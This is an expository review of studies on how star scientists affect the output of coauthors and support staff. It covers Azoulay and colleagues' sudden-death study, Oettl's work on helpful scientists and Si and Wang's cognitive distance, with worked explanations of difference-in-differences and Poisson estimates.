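# Effects of star scientists on the output of collaborators and support staff

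## Star scientists, enabling roles and how their effects are measured

In most fields, a small number of scientists produce a large share of the work that other scientists cite and win a large share of the prizes and grant money. Economists and sociologists call them star scientists, and for about two decades have tried to measure how much a star changes the output of coauthors, departmental colleagues, students and rivals.

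The same unevenness matters to people considering enabling roles, meaning jobs whose results come mainly through other people's work. Technicians, research managers, operations leads and chiefs of staff all hold such roles. If a few researchers produce most of the value, then supporting one of them, at an AI safety organisation for instance, might add more value than greatly improving an average researcher's output. If a researcher produces 20 times the average, a 5% rise in that output equals everything an average researcher produces. But the supporter may not cause that rise, and someone else in the same job might have caused it anyway.

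### How skewed research output is

A star is usually someone in the top few percent by citations, funding, prizes or a similar measure, but the definition varies by study. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied American life scientists and counted as a star anyone who met at least one of seven criteria. Four are based on a whole career: heavy funding, heavy citation, many patents, and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The other three, which identify promising scientists earlier, are a long-term "MERIT" grant from the National Institutes of Health, appointment as a Howard Hughes investigator, and an early-career prize. The resulting group of 10,349 people, roughly 5% of the relevant labour market, ranged from Nobel laureates to many less celebrated laboratory heads.

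Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, used Google Scholar citation totals to measure how unevenly citations are distributed among scientists at eight universities. They left out anyone with fewer than 500 citations, since many of those are students and recent graduates, and counted only the citations above that threshold. On average, the top 10% of scientists held 61% of the citations and the top 1% held 20%, while the bottom half held about 5%. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when, as here, a few cases account for a large share of the total.

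Some of this skew has little to do with individual merit. The totals cover whole careers, so older scientists have had longer to accumulate them (Einstein is ninth on the Princeton list), and fields differ in how freely they cite. Every coauthor also gets full credit for the same paper. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this double counting by dividing credit for each computer science preprint equally among its authors. Its figures imply that in 2025 about 2,500 of 308,600 authors, or 0.8%, wrote some 11% of the papers. The two populations differ too much for a strict comparison, but influence appears to be more concentrated at the top than the number of papers is.

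### Two directions of influence

A spillover is a change in one person's output caused by another person's presence, ideas or help. Spillovers can run both ways between a star and the people who work with them. A star may give a coauthor ideas, criticism and introductions. A technician may keep the star's instruments working, and a manager may take over hiring and budgeting so that the star has more time for research. The effects in the two directions may differ in size, even within one pair of people.

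Most of the famous studies measure what stars do for others. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay and colleagues measured the output of coauthors of stars who died suddenly. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2008) measured the output of scientists who stayed in Germany after the Nazi government dismissed their colleagues. *Superstar Extinction* opens with a line from the Talmud that ranks the person who facilitates the accomplishments of others above the person who accomplishes things alone, but the facilitator in this study is the star rather than someone in a supporting role, such as a laboratory manager.

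The career question requires measuring the opposite effect, that of the supporter on the star. The supporter's marginal contribution is the star's output with that supporter minus the star's output without them. If someone else would otherwise fill the job, the relevant comparison is with the star's output with that replacement. A large effect of stars on their coauthors shows that working relationships can change output, and may hint at how, but it does not establish how much a supporter helps the star, because a coauthor who learns a great deal from a star could still be of very little use to the star.

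### Why good colleagues and high output go together

Productive scientists tend to have productive colleagues and well-staffed laboratories, but Waldinger explains why economists distrust the inference that the colleagues and staff help. Able scientists seek each other out, and good departments hire other good people, which economists call sorting, so colleagues' outputs would be high together even if they never spoke. Colleagues also share conditions that an outsider may not see, such as a new laboratory, which raise everyone's output in the same years.

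A third difficulty is that colleagues influence each other at once. A pair of equations helps here. Let *A* and *B* be the outputs of two researchers, *a* and *b* what each brings independently, and *c* the conditions they share:

*A* = *a* + β*B* + *c*

*B* = *b* + γ*A* + *c*

The number β is the effect of B's output on A, and γ is the effect of A's output on B. Suppose that both are zero, so that neither researcher does anything for the other. If the shared conditions are unrelated to ability, the covariance of their outputs is then cov(*a*, *b*) + var(*c*), which is positive whenever able people pair up or conditions vary from place to place. A correlation therefore appears with no spillover at all. If β and γ are not zero, solving the equations for *A* gives

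*A* = (*a* + β*b* + (1 + β)*c*) / (1 − βγ)

and A's own output now contains γ, because A helps B and some of that help comes back. One observed correlation cannot separate the two effects from each other, let alone from sorting and shared conditions.

Sorting is easy to find in real data. Azoulay and colleagues report that 28% of the coauthors in their sample were among the 10,349 elite scientists, who made up about 5% of the labour market. The gap is wide, partly because people who publish a lot appear on more author lists.

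In *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026) tried to determine whether publishing more leads researchers to have more coauthors, or the reverse. They counted the publications and distinct coauthors of 26,876 Brazilian researchers who had held a competitive national fellowship. The two counts were closely correlated, with 1% more publications corresponding to about 1.3% more coauthors. The team then built two models. In the first, a researcher's publications set the expected number of coauthors, and the actual number varies around it in a geometric distribution, whose spread is about as large as its average. In the second, coauthors set the expected number of publications, with the same kind of variation. For each model, the team sorted the researchers into 100 groups by the supposed cause, generated artificial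 data with the same group averages, and measured how far the real data departed from it.

The model in which productivity shapes collaboration fit the data acceptably (p = 0.40), but the reverse model fit poorly (p = 0.01). Inequality in publications also grew steadily with years since the doctorate, while inequality in coauthors did not, as one would expect if success compounds mainly through output. Frota and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that steady output wins grants, which pay for students and postdoctoral researchers who then become coauthors. If so, a large group around a productive scientist could be partly a result of that productivity.

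The finding deserves some caution. When the team split the sample by field, the reverse model failed or nearly failed in the physical sciences, engineering and biology, but the results for the other five fields were inconclusive. The test also depends on the geometric yardstick, so a bad fit might come from assuming the wrong shape of scatter as well as the wrong direction. Frota and colleagues state that their method uses neither time order nor an intervention, and that it does not estimate what would happen if someone changed a researcher's collaborations. They consider studies of star deaths considerably more decisive on that point. Their records also don't include roles, so they don't distinguish a coauthor who shaped the study from one who supplied a single technical service. The result is a good reason to distrust the raw correlation, but it is weak evidence on whether a particular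 supporter helps.

### Natural experiments and difference-in-differences

If B disappears for reasons unrelated to A, the term β*B* drops out and A's output falls by exactly that amount. The fall measures B's effect on A. Measuring γ, A's effect on B, requires removing A while B stays, so a star's death cannot be used to measure how much the star's technician contributed to the star's output.

Researchers can rarely remove scientists or technicians at random, so they look for natural experiments, which are events outside their control that change some people's circumstances but not others'. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) gives a well-known example from labour economics. In the early 1990s, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food employment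 in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania, where other conditions were likely to develop similarly, and found that the increase had no effect on the number of employees.

The usual calculation for such cases is difference-in-differences. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, define the basic version as the change in the affected group minus the change in the unaffected group. Suppose, as an invented example, that a ministry abolishes the technician's post at some laboratories and not at others, for reasons unrelated to their research. Average papers per laboratory per year might look like this:

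| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories that lost their technician | 10 | 9 |
| Laboratories that kept their technician | 8 | 10 |

The affected laboratories went from 10 papers a year to 9, while the others went from 8 to 10. The estimated effect of the cut is the difference between these changes, −1 − 2 = −3 papers a year. This assumes that without the cut, the affected laboratories would also have gained 2 papers and reached 12. Comparing the affected laboratories before and after the cut, or comparing the two groups after it, gives a loss of only one paper. Both comparisons are misleading, because the first leaves out the growth in the other laboratories and the second leaves out the affected laboratories' initial lead.

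That figure of 12 depends on the assumption, which economists call parallel trends, that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved together beforehand. Azoulay and colleagues went further by choosing comparison scientists whose earlier output had followed a similar path. If both groups would instead have grown by the same percentage, the 25% rise in the comparison group implies 12.5 papers, and the loss becomes 3.5.

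The estimate also requires that people not react before the event and that the event not affect the comparison group. Laboratories that saw the cut coming might rush out papers, which would inflate the "before" figure. If the dismissed technicians went to work for the laboratories in the second row, they would account for part of the +2, and the estimate would overstate the loss.

Even a sound estimate of the output lost when a technician leaves differs slightly from what a job-seeker wants to know, which is how much output would differ if the laboratory had hired someone else. The estimate is too high for this purpose to the extent that the abrupt loss of a technician disrupts work in a way that a different hire five years earlier would not have. It is too low to the extent that the equipment and trained students the technician leaves behind keep producing for a while. The laboratory may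 also find a replacement after some months, in which case the estimate already includes part of the adjustment.

### What the output measures miss

A plain count of papers gives a landmark paper the same weight as a minor one, so most studies measure quality-adjusted output, which weights each publication by the citation rate of its journal or by the paper's own citations. Azoulay and colleagues used the journal impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite the average article in a journal. For example, a scientist with one paper in a journal with an impact factor of 10 and three in journals with a factor of 2 has a plain count of 4 and an adjusted count of 16.

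As they acknowledge, the weakness of journal weights is that they treat every article in a journal the same. This could matter a good deal for stars. Among 15 Nobel laureates, Frahm and Shepelyansky found that the top 1% of a laureate's articles drew about 31% of that laureate's citations on average. Journal weights will miss most of the difference in citations between such an article and others in the same issue.

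The choice of weights also affects how unequal scientists' output appears. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, ranked 144,314 Polish scientists with a formula that raises a journal's percentile rank to the power 2.5. An article in a 99th-percentile journal counts for about 0.98 and one in a 50th-percentile journal for about 0.18. The first therefore counts 5.5 times as much as the second, compared with twice as much if the ranks were used directly. On this measure, the top tenth of scientists usually produced between a third and somewhat more than half of all output, depending on the field and period. A lower exponent would give less weight to the top journals, where these scientists have their clearest advantage.

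Weighting by a paper's own citations avoids the journal problem, but citations take years to arrive and partly follow reputation. As Kwiek and Roszka recall, the sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that eminent scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. If a star's name attracts readers, a coauthor who loses the star may lose citations even if their work is no worse.

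The largest gap in measuring enabling roles concerns people who are missing from the author list. Azoulay and colleagues drew their sample of coauthors from a register of American medical school faculty, so trainees appear only if they later became faculty, and technicians and managers do not appear at all. Their work still contributes to the publication count of the principal investigator (PI), the scientist who heads the laboratory and holds its grants, so it looks like the PI's own productivity. Separating it out requires staff or payroll records that show who worked in which laboratory and when they left.

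Some support does not show up in publication counts at all. For example, a manager who persuades a PI to drop a weak project may lower the laboratory's output for that year on all of these measures.

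## What happens to coauthors when a star scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay and colleagues, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2010) followed the coauthors of stars who died suddenly, most often of heart attacks but also in plane crashes, car accidents and scuba diving accidents. Several other teams have since reused the design.

### Stars, coauthors and comparison scientists

From the 10,349 elite American life scientists, the team selected the 248 who died between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. They then checked obituaries for causes of death and excluded 136 scientists whose colleagues could have expected the death, mostly because of cancer. The remaining 112 stars died at 57 on average, with about 140 papers, 8,190 citations and $11 million in grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Their output had not been falling before they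 died, so a star's gradual decline cannot explain what happened to the coauthors.

The team matched the names on the stars' papers to the register of medical school faculty and found 5,267 coauthors, or 47 per star. The median coauthor had written one paper with the star, and the last joint paper appeared on average nine years before the death. Only about 12% of the coauthors worked at the star's institution. The study is therefore mostly about former collaborators, which makes any effect on their later work more surprising.

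The team also looked for a counterpart for each of these coauthors, a scientist whose star had not died. They sorted scientists into 51,200 cells by six characteristics: the year of their degree, their output that year, their output to date, the number of papers they had written with their star, the time since the last one, and the star's citation total. They then picked a counterpart at random from the coauthor's cell, which was possible for 5,064 of the 5,267 coauthors.

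Collaborations may become more productive for some years and then fade, whether or not the star dies. The matched scientists were at a similar stage of a similar collaboration, so they show how much fading to expect without a death. It would have been simpler to compare coauthors whose star had just died with coauthors whose star died in some other year, but people who lost a star earlier make a poor benchmark if a death puts later output on a downward path.

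### The model

The estimating equation is a difference-in-differences comparison in percentage form:

E[yⱼₜ] = exp[β₀ + β₁ × AfterDeathᵢₜ + f(Ageⱼₜ) + δₜ + γᵢⱼ]

The β and γ terms here are unrelated to those in the earlier equations for two researchers. The terms have these meanings:

- E[yⱼₜ] is the expected output of coauthor *j* in year *t*, usually papers weighted by journal impact factor.
- β₀ is a constant.
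- AfterDeathᵢₜ equals 1 from the year after star *i* dies and 0 before that. It is always 0 for the comparison scientists. Its coefficient, β₁, is the effect the study sets out to measure.
- f(Ageⱼₜ) allows output to rise and fall over a career. It consists of 17 separate adjustments, one for each bracket of years since the coauthor's degree.
- δₜ is an adjustment for each calendar year, which absorbs changes that affect everyone, such as growth in the number of journals.
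- γᵢⱼ is a fixed effect, meaning a separate constant for each pair of star and coauthor. It absorbs everything about the pair that stays the same, including the coauthor's talent and training, so the model compares each coauthor with their own past.

The terms are inside an exponential, so they multiply output instead of adding to it. If β₁ is −0.086, a coauthor who would otherwise have produced 20 impact-weighted papers a year produces 20 × exp(−0.086), or about 18.4. The parallel trends assumption therefore applies to percentage changes in output.

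The team estimated the equation with a Poisson model, a standard tool for counts. An ordinary regression on the logarithm of output would have failed, because coauthors published nothing in about a quarter of the years and zero has no logarithm. The Poisson estimates are reliable if the equation describes average output correctly, even if output does not exactly follow a Poisson distribution. Coauthors of the same star may share good and bad years, so the team grouped them by star when calculating the margins of error. The precision of the estimates therefore depends, in effect, on the number of deaths, 112, and not on the thousands of coauthors.

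### How much output coauthors lost

With the comparison scientists included, the coefficient for all papers was −0.086. For papers that the coauthor wrote without the star, it was −0.054. To turn a coefficient into a percentage loss, take its exponential and subtract the result from 1:

1 − exp(−0.086) = 1 − 0.918 = 0.082, or 8.2%

1 − exp(−0.054) = 1 − 0.947 = 0.053, or 5.3%

Both results are statistically significant at the 5% level, which means an estimate this far from zero would turn up less than one time in 20 if the true effect were zero. The estimates are still quite uncertain, as the standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 4% to 13% for all papers and 1% to 10% for papers written without the star.

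The 5.3% figure is the better measure of a spillover because it excludes papers written with the star. Some loss of joint work is inevitable when a star dies, and it is partly a loss of the star's own output. A fall in the coauthors' other papers means that the star had been affecting work they did alone or with other people.

The loss grew year by year, became statistically significant three to four years after the death, and showed no recovery in the 15 years plotted. Azoulay and colleagues argue that grief would have caused the largest losses in the first years. They suggest that coauthors needed time to use up the star's last ideas, and that the star's absence may have hurt most when a grant came up for renewal, typically after three to five years. The evidence that the loss is permanent is weaker for the later years, because the data stop in 2006 and only stars who died by 1991 have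 coauthors with a full 15 years of later output.

The decline was steepest for the most-cited papers. The team could count citations to individual papers for the 28% of coauthors who were themselves in the elite group. These coauthors' output fell by about 6% on the journal-weighted measure, but their output of papers in the top 1% by citations fell by about 15%. If a few papers account for much of a field's progress, the journal-weighted figure may understate the loss. Coauthors also won about 9% fewer NIH grants after the death, though that result is significant only at the 10% level.

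Azoulay and colleagues lowered their main estimate of the loss as the work developed. Their December 2007 draft, which covered 137 stars, put it at 8 to 18%. The version released a year later gave 5 to 10%, a range that still circulates in press coverage such as MIT News' *When 'superstar' scientists die*. The final range is 5 to 8%.

### Checks on the estimate

As a check, the team assigned random dates of death to the comparison scientists' star coauthors, who had not died, and ran the same analysis 500 times. The average effect was almost exactly zero, so the method does not produce a decline by itself.

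The result also held when the team removed the seven stars with the most coauthors. It was more sensitive to the star's age, and adjusting for age cut the loss from 8.2% to 6.4%. The loss was 10.7% for coauthors of stars who died at 60 or younger. For coauthors of stars who died at 75 or older, it was 5% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This makes sense if older stars had fewer new ideas left to pass on.

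A star's death may also affect the comparison scientists. Coauthors of the 10,349 elite scientists make up 65% of the labour market, so a comparison scientist might well have collaborated with someone who lost a star. Dropping people with such close links raised the estimated loss to 9.2%, which is consistent with the main figure slightly understating the effect.

The loss was smaller and less certain when colleagues could foresee the death. Among 6,515 coauthors of those 136 stars, total output fell by 3.7%, significant only at the 10% level, and the number of papers written without the star did not fall. Azoulay and colleagues think that coauthors, and perhaps the stars themselves, adjusted before the death, which would lower output in the "before" period and hide part of the loss. The year-by-year estimates do start to fall before the death, but by amounts too small to distinguish from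 zero. Part of the 5.3% loss after sudden deaths may also have come from their abruptness, in which case an orderly departure would reduce coauthors' output less. The difference between sudden and foreseen deaths could also be due to chance, since the two estimates for papers without the star differ by less than two standard errors.

More recently, *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, 2026) sup
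ports the basic finding with its own sample of 63 life scientists who died suddenly between 1995 and 2008. It uses newer methods that avoid a known flaw in older studies of events spread over many years, where people already affected by one event can become the benchmark for people affected later. Ten years after a death, coauthors were publishing about 1.5 fewer papers a year than expected. The loss varied with how closely the coauthor's expertise matched the star's.

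### Why coauthors lost output

A coauthor's output might fall after a star dies because the team has lost a skill, because the star can no longer use their influence to help, or because the star no longer supplies ideas. These explanations differ on which coauthors should lose the most. To compare them, Azoulay and colleagues added a term to the model that applies only after the death and only to one group, such as coauthors who had worked with the star recently. Its coefficient measures how much more, or less, that group lost than the other coauthors. The group's total loss is the sum of this coefficient and the one for the other coauthors, converted to a percentage after adding.

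| Group | Loss for the comparison group | Extra coefficient | Total loss for this group | Extra effect significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 9 papers with the star | 7.3% (1 or 2 papers) | −0.044 | 11.3% | No |
| 10 or more papers with the star | 7.3% (1 or 2 papers) | −0.026 | 9.7% | No |
| Joint paper in the star's last three years | 8.3% | −0.022 | 10.3% | No |
| Star among the most central in the coauthor network | 6.5% | −0.031 | 9.3% | No |
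| Former trainee of the star | 8.2% | +0.056 | 3.0% | No |
| Top quarter by shared keywords | 6.5% | −0.115 | 16.6% | At the 5% level |
| Star in the top quarter by citations | 3.3% | −0.082 | 11.0% | At the 10% level |
| Star in the top quarter by NIH funding | 6.8% | −0.026 | 9.2% | No |
| Same institution as the star | 8.8% | +0.042 | 4.9% | No |

#### Lost skills

Coauthors with ten or more joint papers lost slightly more output than those with one or two, and recent coauthors lost slightly more than earlier ones, but neither difference was significant. We would expect larger differences if teams had relied on the star for a technique that nobody else had mastered. The closest coauthors even appear to have written about 6% more papers without the star after the death, perhaps because they found new partners, though that estimate is imprecise. Interrupted projects also don't explain well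 why the loss takes years to appear and then persists.

Still, these tests could easily miss a real difference. Pairs with ten or more joint papers make up only about 5% of the sample, and the margin of error around their extra loss is wide enough to include a further fall of nearly 15%. People who had barely worked with the star also lost output, so lost skills cannot explain the whole decline, but a close collaborator's skills may still be hard to replace.

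#### Lost access to money and contacts

Stars may help coauthors get grants, introductions or a friendly hearing from editors. If so, a star's death would mostly move resources from one group of scientists to another, with little loss to science as a whole. The team found that coauthors did not suffer more when the star, or another of the star's coauthors, had recently sat on an NIH review panel, which scores grant applications. Coauthors also did not lose significantly more when the star was a central link between other scientists, measured by how often the shortest chain of coauthors between two people ran through the star.

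Former trainees had a smaller estimated loss than other coauthors, even though they should also depend heavily on a patron's favour. The difference was not significant. The final estimates do not support the claim, in an MIT News report on the earlier version, that a former trainee might lose twice as much as a collaborator less involved in the star's area.

The panel test is weak because only about 4.5% of the 112 stars, or five people, had sat on a review panel in their last five years. Azoulay and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not test every version of the explanation, such as the possibility that a star influenced journal editors or was one. They do note that the losses extended to papers without the star's name and took years to appear, which counts against the related idea that reviewers simply favour papers with a famous name on them.

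#### Lost ideas

If coauthors' output falls because they lose the star's ideas, it should fall most for those working on the star's own topics. To measure this intellectual proximity, the team used the subject keywords that librarians at the National Library of Medicine attach to every paper. They calculated the share of keywords on a coauthor's papers from the five years before the death that also appeared on the star's papers, excluding papers the two wrote together.

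Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally, rivals who shared a Nobel Prize in 1977 for work on brain hormones, illustrate the measure. Over five years, Guillemin's papers carried 220 different keywords, 147 of which also appeared on Schally's, so his overlap with Schally is 147/220, or 0.67. Schally's papers carried 534 keywords, so his overlap with Guillemin is 147/534, or 0.28. The two values differ by design, because Schally's broad programme covered most of Guillemin's, but Guillemin's did not cover most of Schally's.

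Coauthors in the top quarter of overlap lost far more than the rest. The base coefficient was −0.067, a loss of 6.5%, which applies to the other three quarters. The extra coefficient was −0.115, which corresponds to a further loss of 10.9%. (The article's text gives 12.2%, apparently from a slip in the conversion.) The total for the top quarter is therefore

1 − exp(−0.067 − 0.115) = 1 − exp(−0.182) = 0.166, or 16.6%.

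Coauthors of the most-cited stars lost about 11% of their output, while coauthors of the others lost 3.3%, which is not distinguishable from zero. The star's funding made no such difference. In a model with both citations and funding, the citation effect barely changed and the funding effect shrank further. The researchers conclude that coauthors missed the quality of the star's ideas more than the money the star controlled, and that the death of an ordinary coauthor would probably not cause a similar loss.

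They also looked at "accidental" coauthors, who had shared papers with the star only when both names were in the middle of the author list. In the life sciences, the people most responsible for a paper are usually listed first or last, so two people in the middle may hardly have met. These coauthors had no net loss, but their difference from other coauthors was significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level when the model also controlled for how much and how recently the pair had worked together. On this evidence, appearing on the same paper is not enough to give someone access to the star's ideas.

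Azoulay and colleagues describe the affected scientists as an "invisible college", an old term for people in different institutions who work on the same problems and keep up with one another. They rightly call their evidence for it circumstantial. The keyword result is barely significant at the 5% level, and only at the 10% level in one of the fuller models. The citation result is significant at the 10% level at best. The team also tested about a dozen characteristics in these comparisons, so one would expect roughly one to pass the 10% threshold by chance. Three passed, all in the direction one would expect if lost ideas were the cause. Lost ideas are therefore the best-supported of the three explanations, but the 16.6% figure could be well off.

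#### Being in the same place

Coauthors at the star's own institution lost no more output than coauthors elsewhere, which Azoulay told MIT News was the big surprise. The estimate may combine effects that cancel out. Local colleagues lose conversation with the star and an ally in the competition for laboratory space and other internal resources, but the institution may try to make up for the loss. Azoulay and colleagues accept that their estimate cannot separate these effects, so it is weak evidence on whether working near a star is useful.

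### Adding up the loss across 47 coauthors

A loss of 8.2% sounds modest for one coauthor, but each star had many:

47 × 0.082 = 3.9

After a star's death, the coauthors together thus lost about as much output each year as 3.9 average coauthors produce. A version of the model that measures the loss in impact-weighted papers instead of percentages gives nearly the same result. Each coauthor lost about 1.53 of these papers a year, from an average of 19, so all 47 lost 72, the output of 3.8 average coauthors. Counting only papers written without the star, the loss was 5.3%, or 2.5 average coauthors in total. Stars had from 3 to 178 coauthors, with a median of 37, so the typical total loss is somewhat lower.

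The total of 72 includes some missing papers more than once. Suppose the death prevents a paper that three of the 47 coauthors would have written together for a journal with an impact factor of 10. Each of the three loses 10, which adds 30 to the total for one paper worth 10. The ratio of 3.9 is less distorted, because the average coauthor's yearly output of 19 also gives full credit for shared papers. If the missing papers had about as many authors as other papers, the two errors would roughly cancel. The 5.3% figure and the corresponding 2.5 are better suited to adding spillovers to the star's direct output, because the 8.2% figure also includes papers with the star, which overlap with the star's own lost output.

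By the time they died, the stars had published about 140 papers each, roughly 1.6 times the 88 or so published by each coauthor, over careers about eight years longer. By this crude measure, a star's contribution to other people's papers was at least comparable to the star's own output. But paper counts overstate the coauthors' relative contribution, since stars' papers tend to attract more citations.

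The sum also leaves out a good deal:

- It omits many coauthors. The team dropped anyone whose name could match more than one person in the faculty register. For Jeffrey Isner, a pioneer of gene therapy who died in 2001, the search gave 355 matches, and only 177 were unambiguous. Coauthors outside American medical schools are mostly missing as well.
- It omits scientists who never wrote with the star but used the star's ideas.
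- It covers only output lost after the death. Whatever coauthors learned earlier and kept using does not show up as a loss.
- It ignores costs. A star who advises 47 people has less time for other work, and the coauthors may have paid for the association in some way, for instance by accepting lower wages.
- It ignores gains elsewhere. Other scientists may move into the space that a star leaves, and later research found such growth in the stars' own fields.

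Most of these omissions make the sum too low as a measure of a star's total contribution, but the last two make it too high as a measure of what science loses overall. The figure is most useful as a rough estimate. It is also an average over many people, and there may have been no coauthor whose loss was close to 8.2%.

### Which scientists the result covers

The loss was largest for coauthors early in their careers and declined steadily with experience, until it was indistinguishable from zero for those more than 25 years past their degree. The median coauthor was 23 years past it, so a large part of the sample fell into the group with no clear loss. Coauthors who had no other elite collaborator lost 15.3%, while members of the National Academy of Sciences and holders of the most selective grants lost nothing on average. A coauthor's own NIH funding offered no clear protection.

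This pattern fits the idea that stars matter most to people who have few substitutes for them. It also shows that the 8.2% average already includes some replacement, because some coauthors evidently turned to other collaborators after the death.

The coauthors in the study were established scientists. Many ran their own laboratories, and more than half had led a project funded by the NIH's main type of research grant. Only about 8% had trained under the star, and Azoulay and colleagues describe their results as spillovers between laboratories rather than effects of a mentor on students. The results do not apply to technicians or laboratory managers, whose jobs may disappear when a star dies.

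All the stars worked in the life sciences in the United States, where public research money is unusually plentiful and many faculty must raise part of their own salaries from grants. That gives them a strong incentive to keep publishing even after a star dies. Azoulay and colleagues warn that collaboration may work differently in fields where progress depends more on expensive equipment. The people who run that equipment probably matter more in those fields.

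## Which collaborators are hard to replace

The loss after a star's death varies widely around the average, depending on the collaborator. Later studies found that several qualities besides brilliance make a collaborator hard to replace, including some that a capable colleague with a modest record can have.

### Helpfulness

Scientific papers often end by thanking people who helped but are not authors. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, used these acknowledgements to distinguish helpful scientists from those who were only productive. Software extracted the names of people thanked in 50,541 articles in *The Journal of Immunology*, about three per article. A scientist counted as highly helpful after ranking in the top 20% by acknowledgements in any one year, which took three mentions in 1995. To count as highly productive, a scientist had to rank in the top 5% in some year both by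 citations and by number of papers weighted by journal impact factor.

The two qualities were only loosely related, so Oettl could sort 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008 into four types. The last column shows how much their coauthors' impact-weighted output changed, compared with the change after a nonstar's death. It leaves out papers written with the person who died.

| Type | Productivity | Helpfulness | Deaths | Average papers | Average acknowledgements | Extra change in coauthors' output |
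|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-star | High | High | 35 | 83 | 11.5 | −16% |
| Lone wolf | High | Average | 17 | 59 | 1.9 | +8% (not significant) |
| Maven | Average | High | 28 | 28 | 3.3 | −14% |
| Nonstar | Average | Average | 69 | 23 | 0.4 | Baseline |

After a nonstar's death, coauthors' weighted output fell by about 4%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Their output fell more after the death of a maven than after the death of a lone wolf, even though lone wolves had published twice as much. When Oettl entered helpfulness and productivity in one model, coauthors' output fell by an additional 19% if the scientist who died had been helpful, but no further if the scientist had been highly productive.

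Oettl summarises this as a fall in quality but not quantity, compared with the effect of a nonstar's death. Coauthors of nonstars published about 12% fewer papers after the death, and coauthors of the other types did not differ significantly from them. Losing a helpful scientist also lowered the quality of coauthors' papers. Citations to their later work fell by 22% more after an all-star's death than after a nonstar's, and by 27% more after a maven's.

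These estimates are less certain than they look. Oettl treated each pair of scientists as independent evidence when calculating the margins of error, but one death affects dozens of coauthors. With only 28 mavens and 17 lone wolves, a few unusual people could strongly affect the results. The measure of helpfulness also relies on few acknowledgements, with the average maven receiving about three in this journal over a career.

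Authors may also thank powerful people for reasons other than help. Excluding anyone who had served on the journal's editorial board barely changed the results. Excluding the coauthors' papers in that journal reduced the extra losses only to about 13% for all-stars and 12% for mavens. Favour from that journal therefore explains little of the effect.

#### Advice and technical help

Oettl then used keywords to sort the acknowledgements by kind of help. For each kind, a separate model compared the deaths of scientists who often gave it with the other deaths:

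| Kind of help | Extra loss for coauthors | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas, advice and criticism | 15% | At the 1% level |
| Tests and specialised techniques | 14% | At the 10% level |
| Cells, antibodies and other materials | 10% | At the 5% level |
| General technical assistance | 4% | No |

Oettl explains that good criticism is scarce, whereas laboratories can hire someone else for routine technical work and can find another supplier of materials after a search. The estimates are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. The 95% range for technical assistance, from a loss of about 17% to a gain of about 10%, includes the estimate for advice. Help with tests is also hands-on work, and its estimated effect is almost as large as that of advice. Scarcity may therefore matter more than whether the help is intellectual or practical. In addition, the people who died were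 publishing scientists who sometimes gave technical help, not full-time technicians.

Some of a helpful person's contribution may outlast them. Samila, Oettl and Hasan (2021), in *Helpful Behavior and the Durability of Collaborative Ties*, studied 11,084 pairs of immunologists who shared a third coauthor. When an unhelpful third coauthor died, the probability that the remaining two would work together again fell by 5 to 12 percentage points, compared with similar pairs whose third coauthor lived. Pairs who lost a helpful coauthor kept collaborating. Samila and colleagues also found signs that helpful scientists make their coauthors more helpful. If so, the fall in output after a death understates such a person's contribution.

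### Closeness of thinking

Criticising a colleague's ideas well requires understanding them, so the most useful advisers might be those who work on similar problems. The keyword result in *Superstar Extinction* suggested this. Si and Wang tested the idea with a different measure, cognitive distance, which is based on the journals in which two scientists publish. It can therefore also be used outside biomedicine, where the keywords are not available.

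They first counted how often each journal in the Web of Science, a large citation database, cited every other journal between 1980 and 2013. If *c*(*a*, *k*) is the number of times journal *a* cited journal *k*, the distance between journals *a* and *b* is

*d*(*a*, *b*) = 1 − Σₖ *c*(*a*, *k*) *c*(*b*, *k*) / √[Σₖ *c*(*a*, *k*)² × Σₖ *c*(*b*, *k*)²]

The distance between two journals is 0 if they cite the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if they cite none in common. The distance between two scientists is the average journal distance across all pairings of a paper by one with a paper by the other, excluding their joint papers.

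Suppose a coauthor has three papers in journal X and one in journal Y, while the star has two papers, both in X. Of the eight possible pairings of their papers, six are X with X, at a distance of 0, and two are Y with X. If X and Y are 0.8 apart, the distance between the scientists is (6 × 0 + 2 × 0.8) / 8 = 0.2.

The 9,263 pairs in the study had an average distance of 0.62. Si and Wang called the nearest 40% close, the next 45% middle and the furthest 15% distant. The middle group's output did not change significantly after the star's death. The table shows the results for the other two groups.

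| Coauthors' output | Close | Distant |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | −11.1% | −13.5% |
| Papers weighted by impact factor | −18.3% | −3.5% (not significant) |
| Papers in the top half by citations | −13.3% | −9.8% |
| Papers in the top 15% by citations | −10.6% | −3.9% (not significant) |

Only close coauthors lost high-quality output, but both close and distant coauthors published fewer papers. Si and Wang explain the difference with a simple model of the loss at distance *d*:

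loss(*d*) = *w*₁(1 − *d*)^α + *w*₂*d*^β, with α and β greater than 1

The first term represents ideas and know-how, which pass most easily between people with similar expertise, so it is largest when *d* is 0. The second represents skills the coauthor lacks and is largest when *d* is 1. If the best work depends almost entirely on shared know-how, *w*₂ is close to zero and the loss of quality shrinks steadily with distance. If the number of papers depends on both, the loss of papers first falls with distance and then rises.

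The evidence for the U shape is weaker than the table suggests. Si and Wang chose the boundaries between the groups after plotting the results, although other boundaries gave similar findings. A formal test could not rule out that the loss only rises or only falls with distance (p = 0.16). Distant coauthors had no clear long-run decline when Si and Wang followed them separately in a model suited to counts. The evidence mainly shows that distant coauthors did worse than the middle group.

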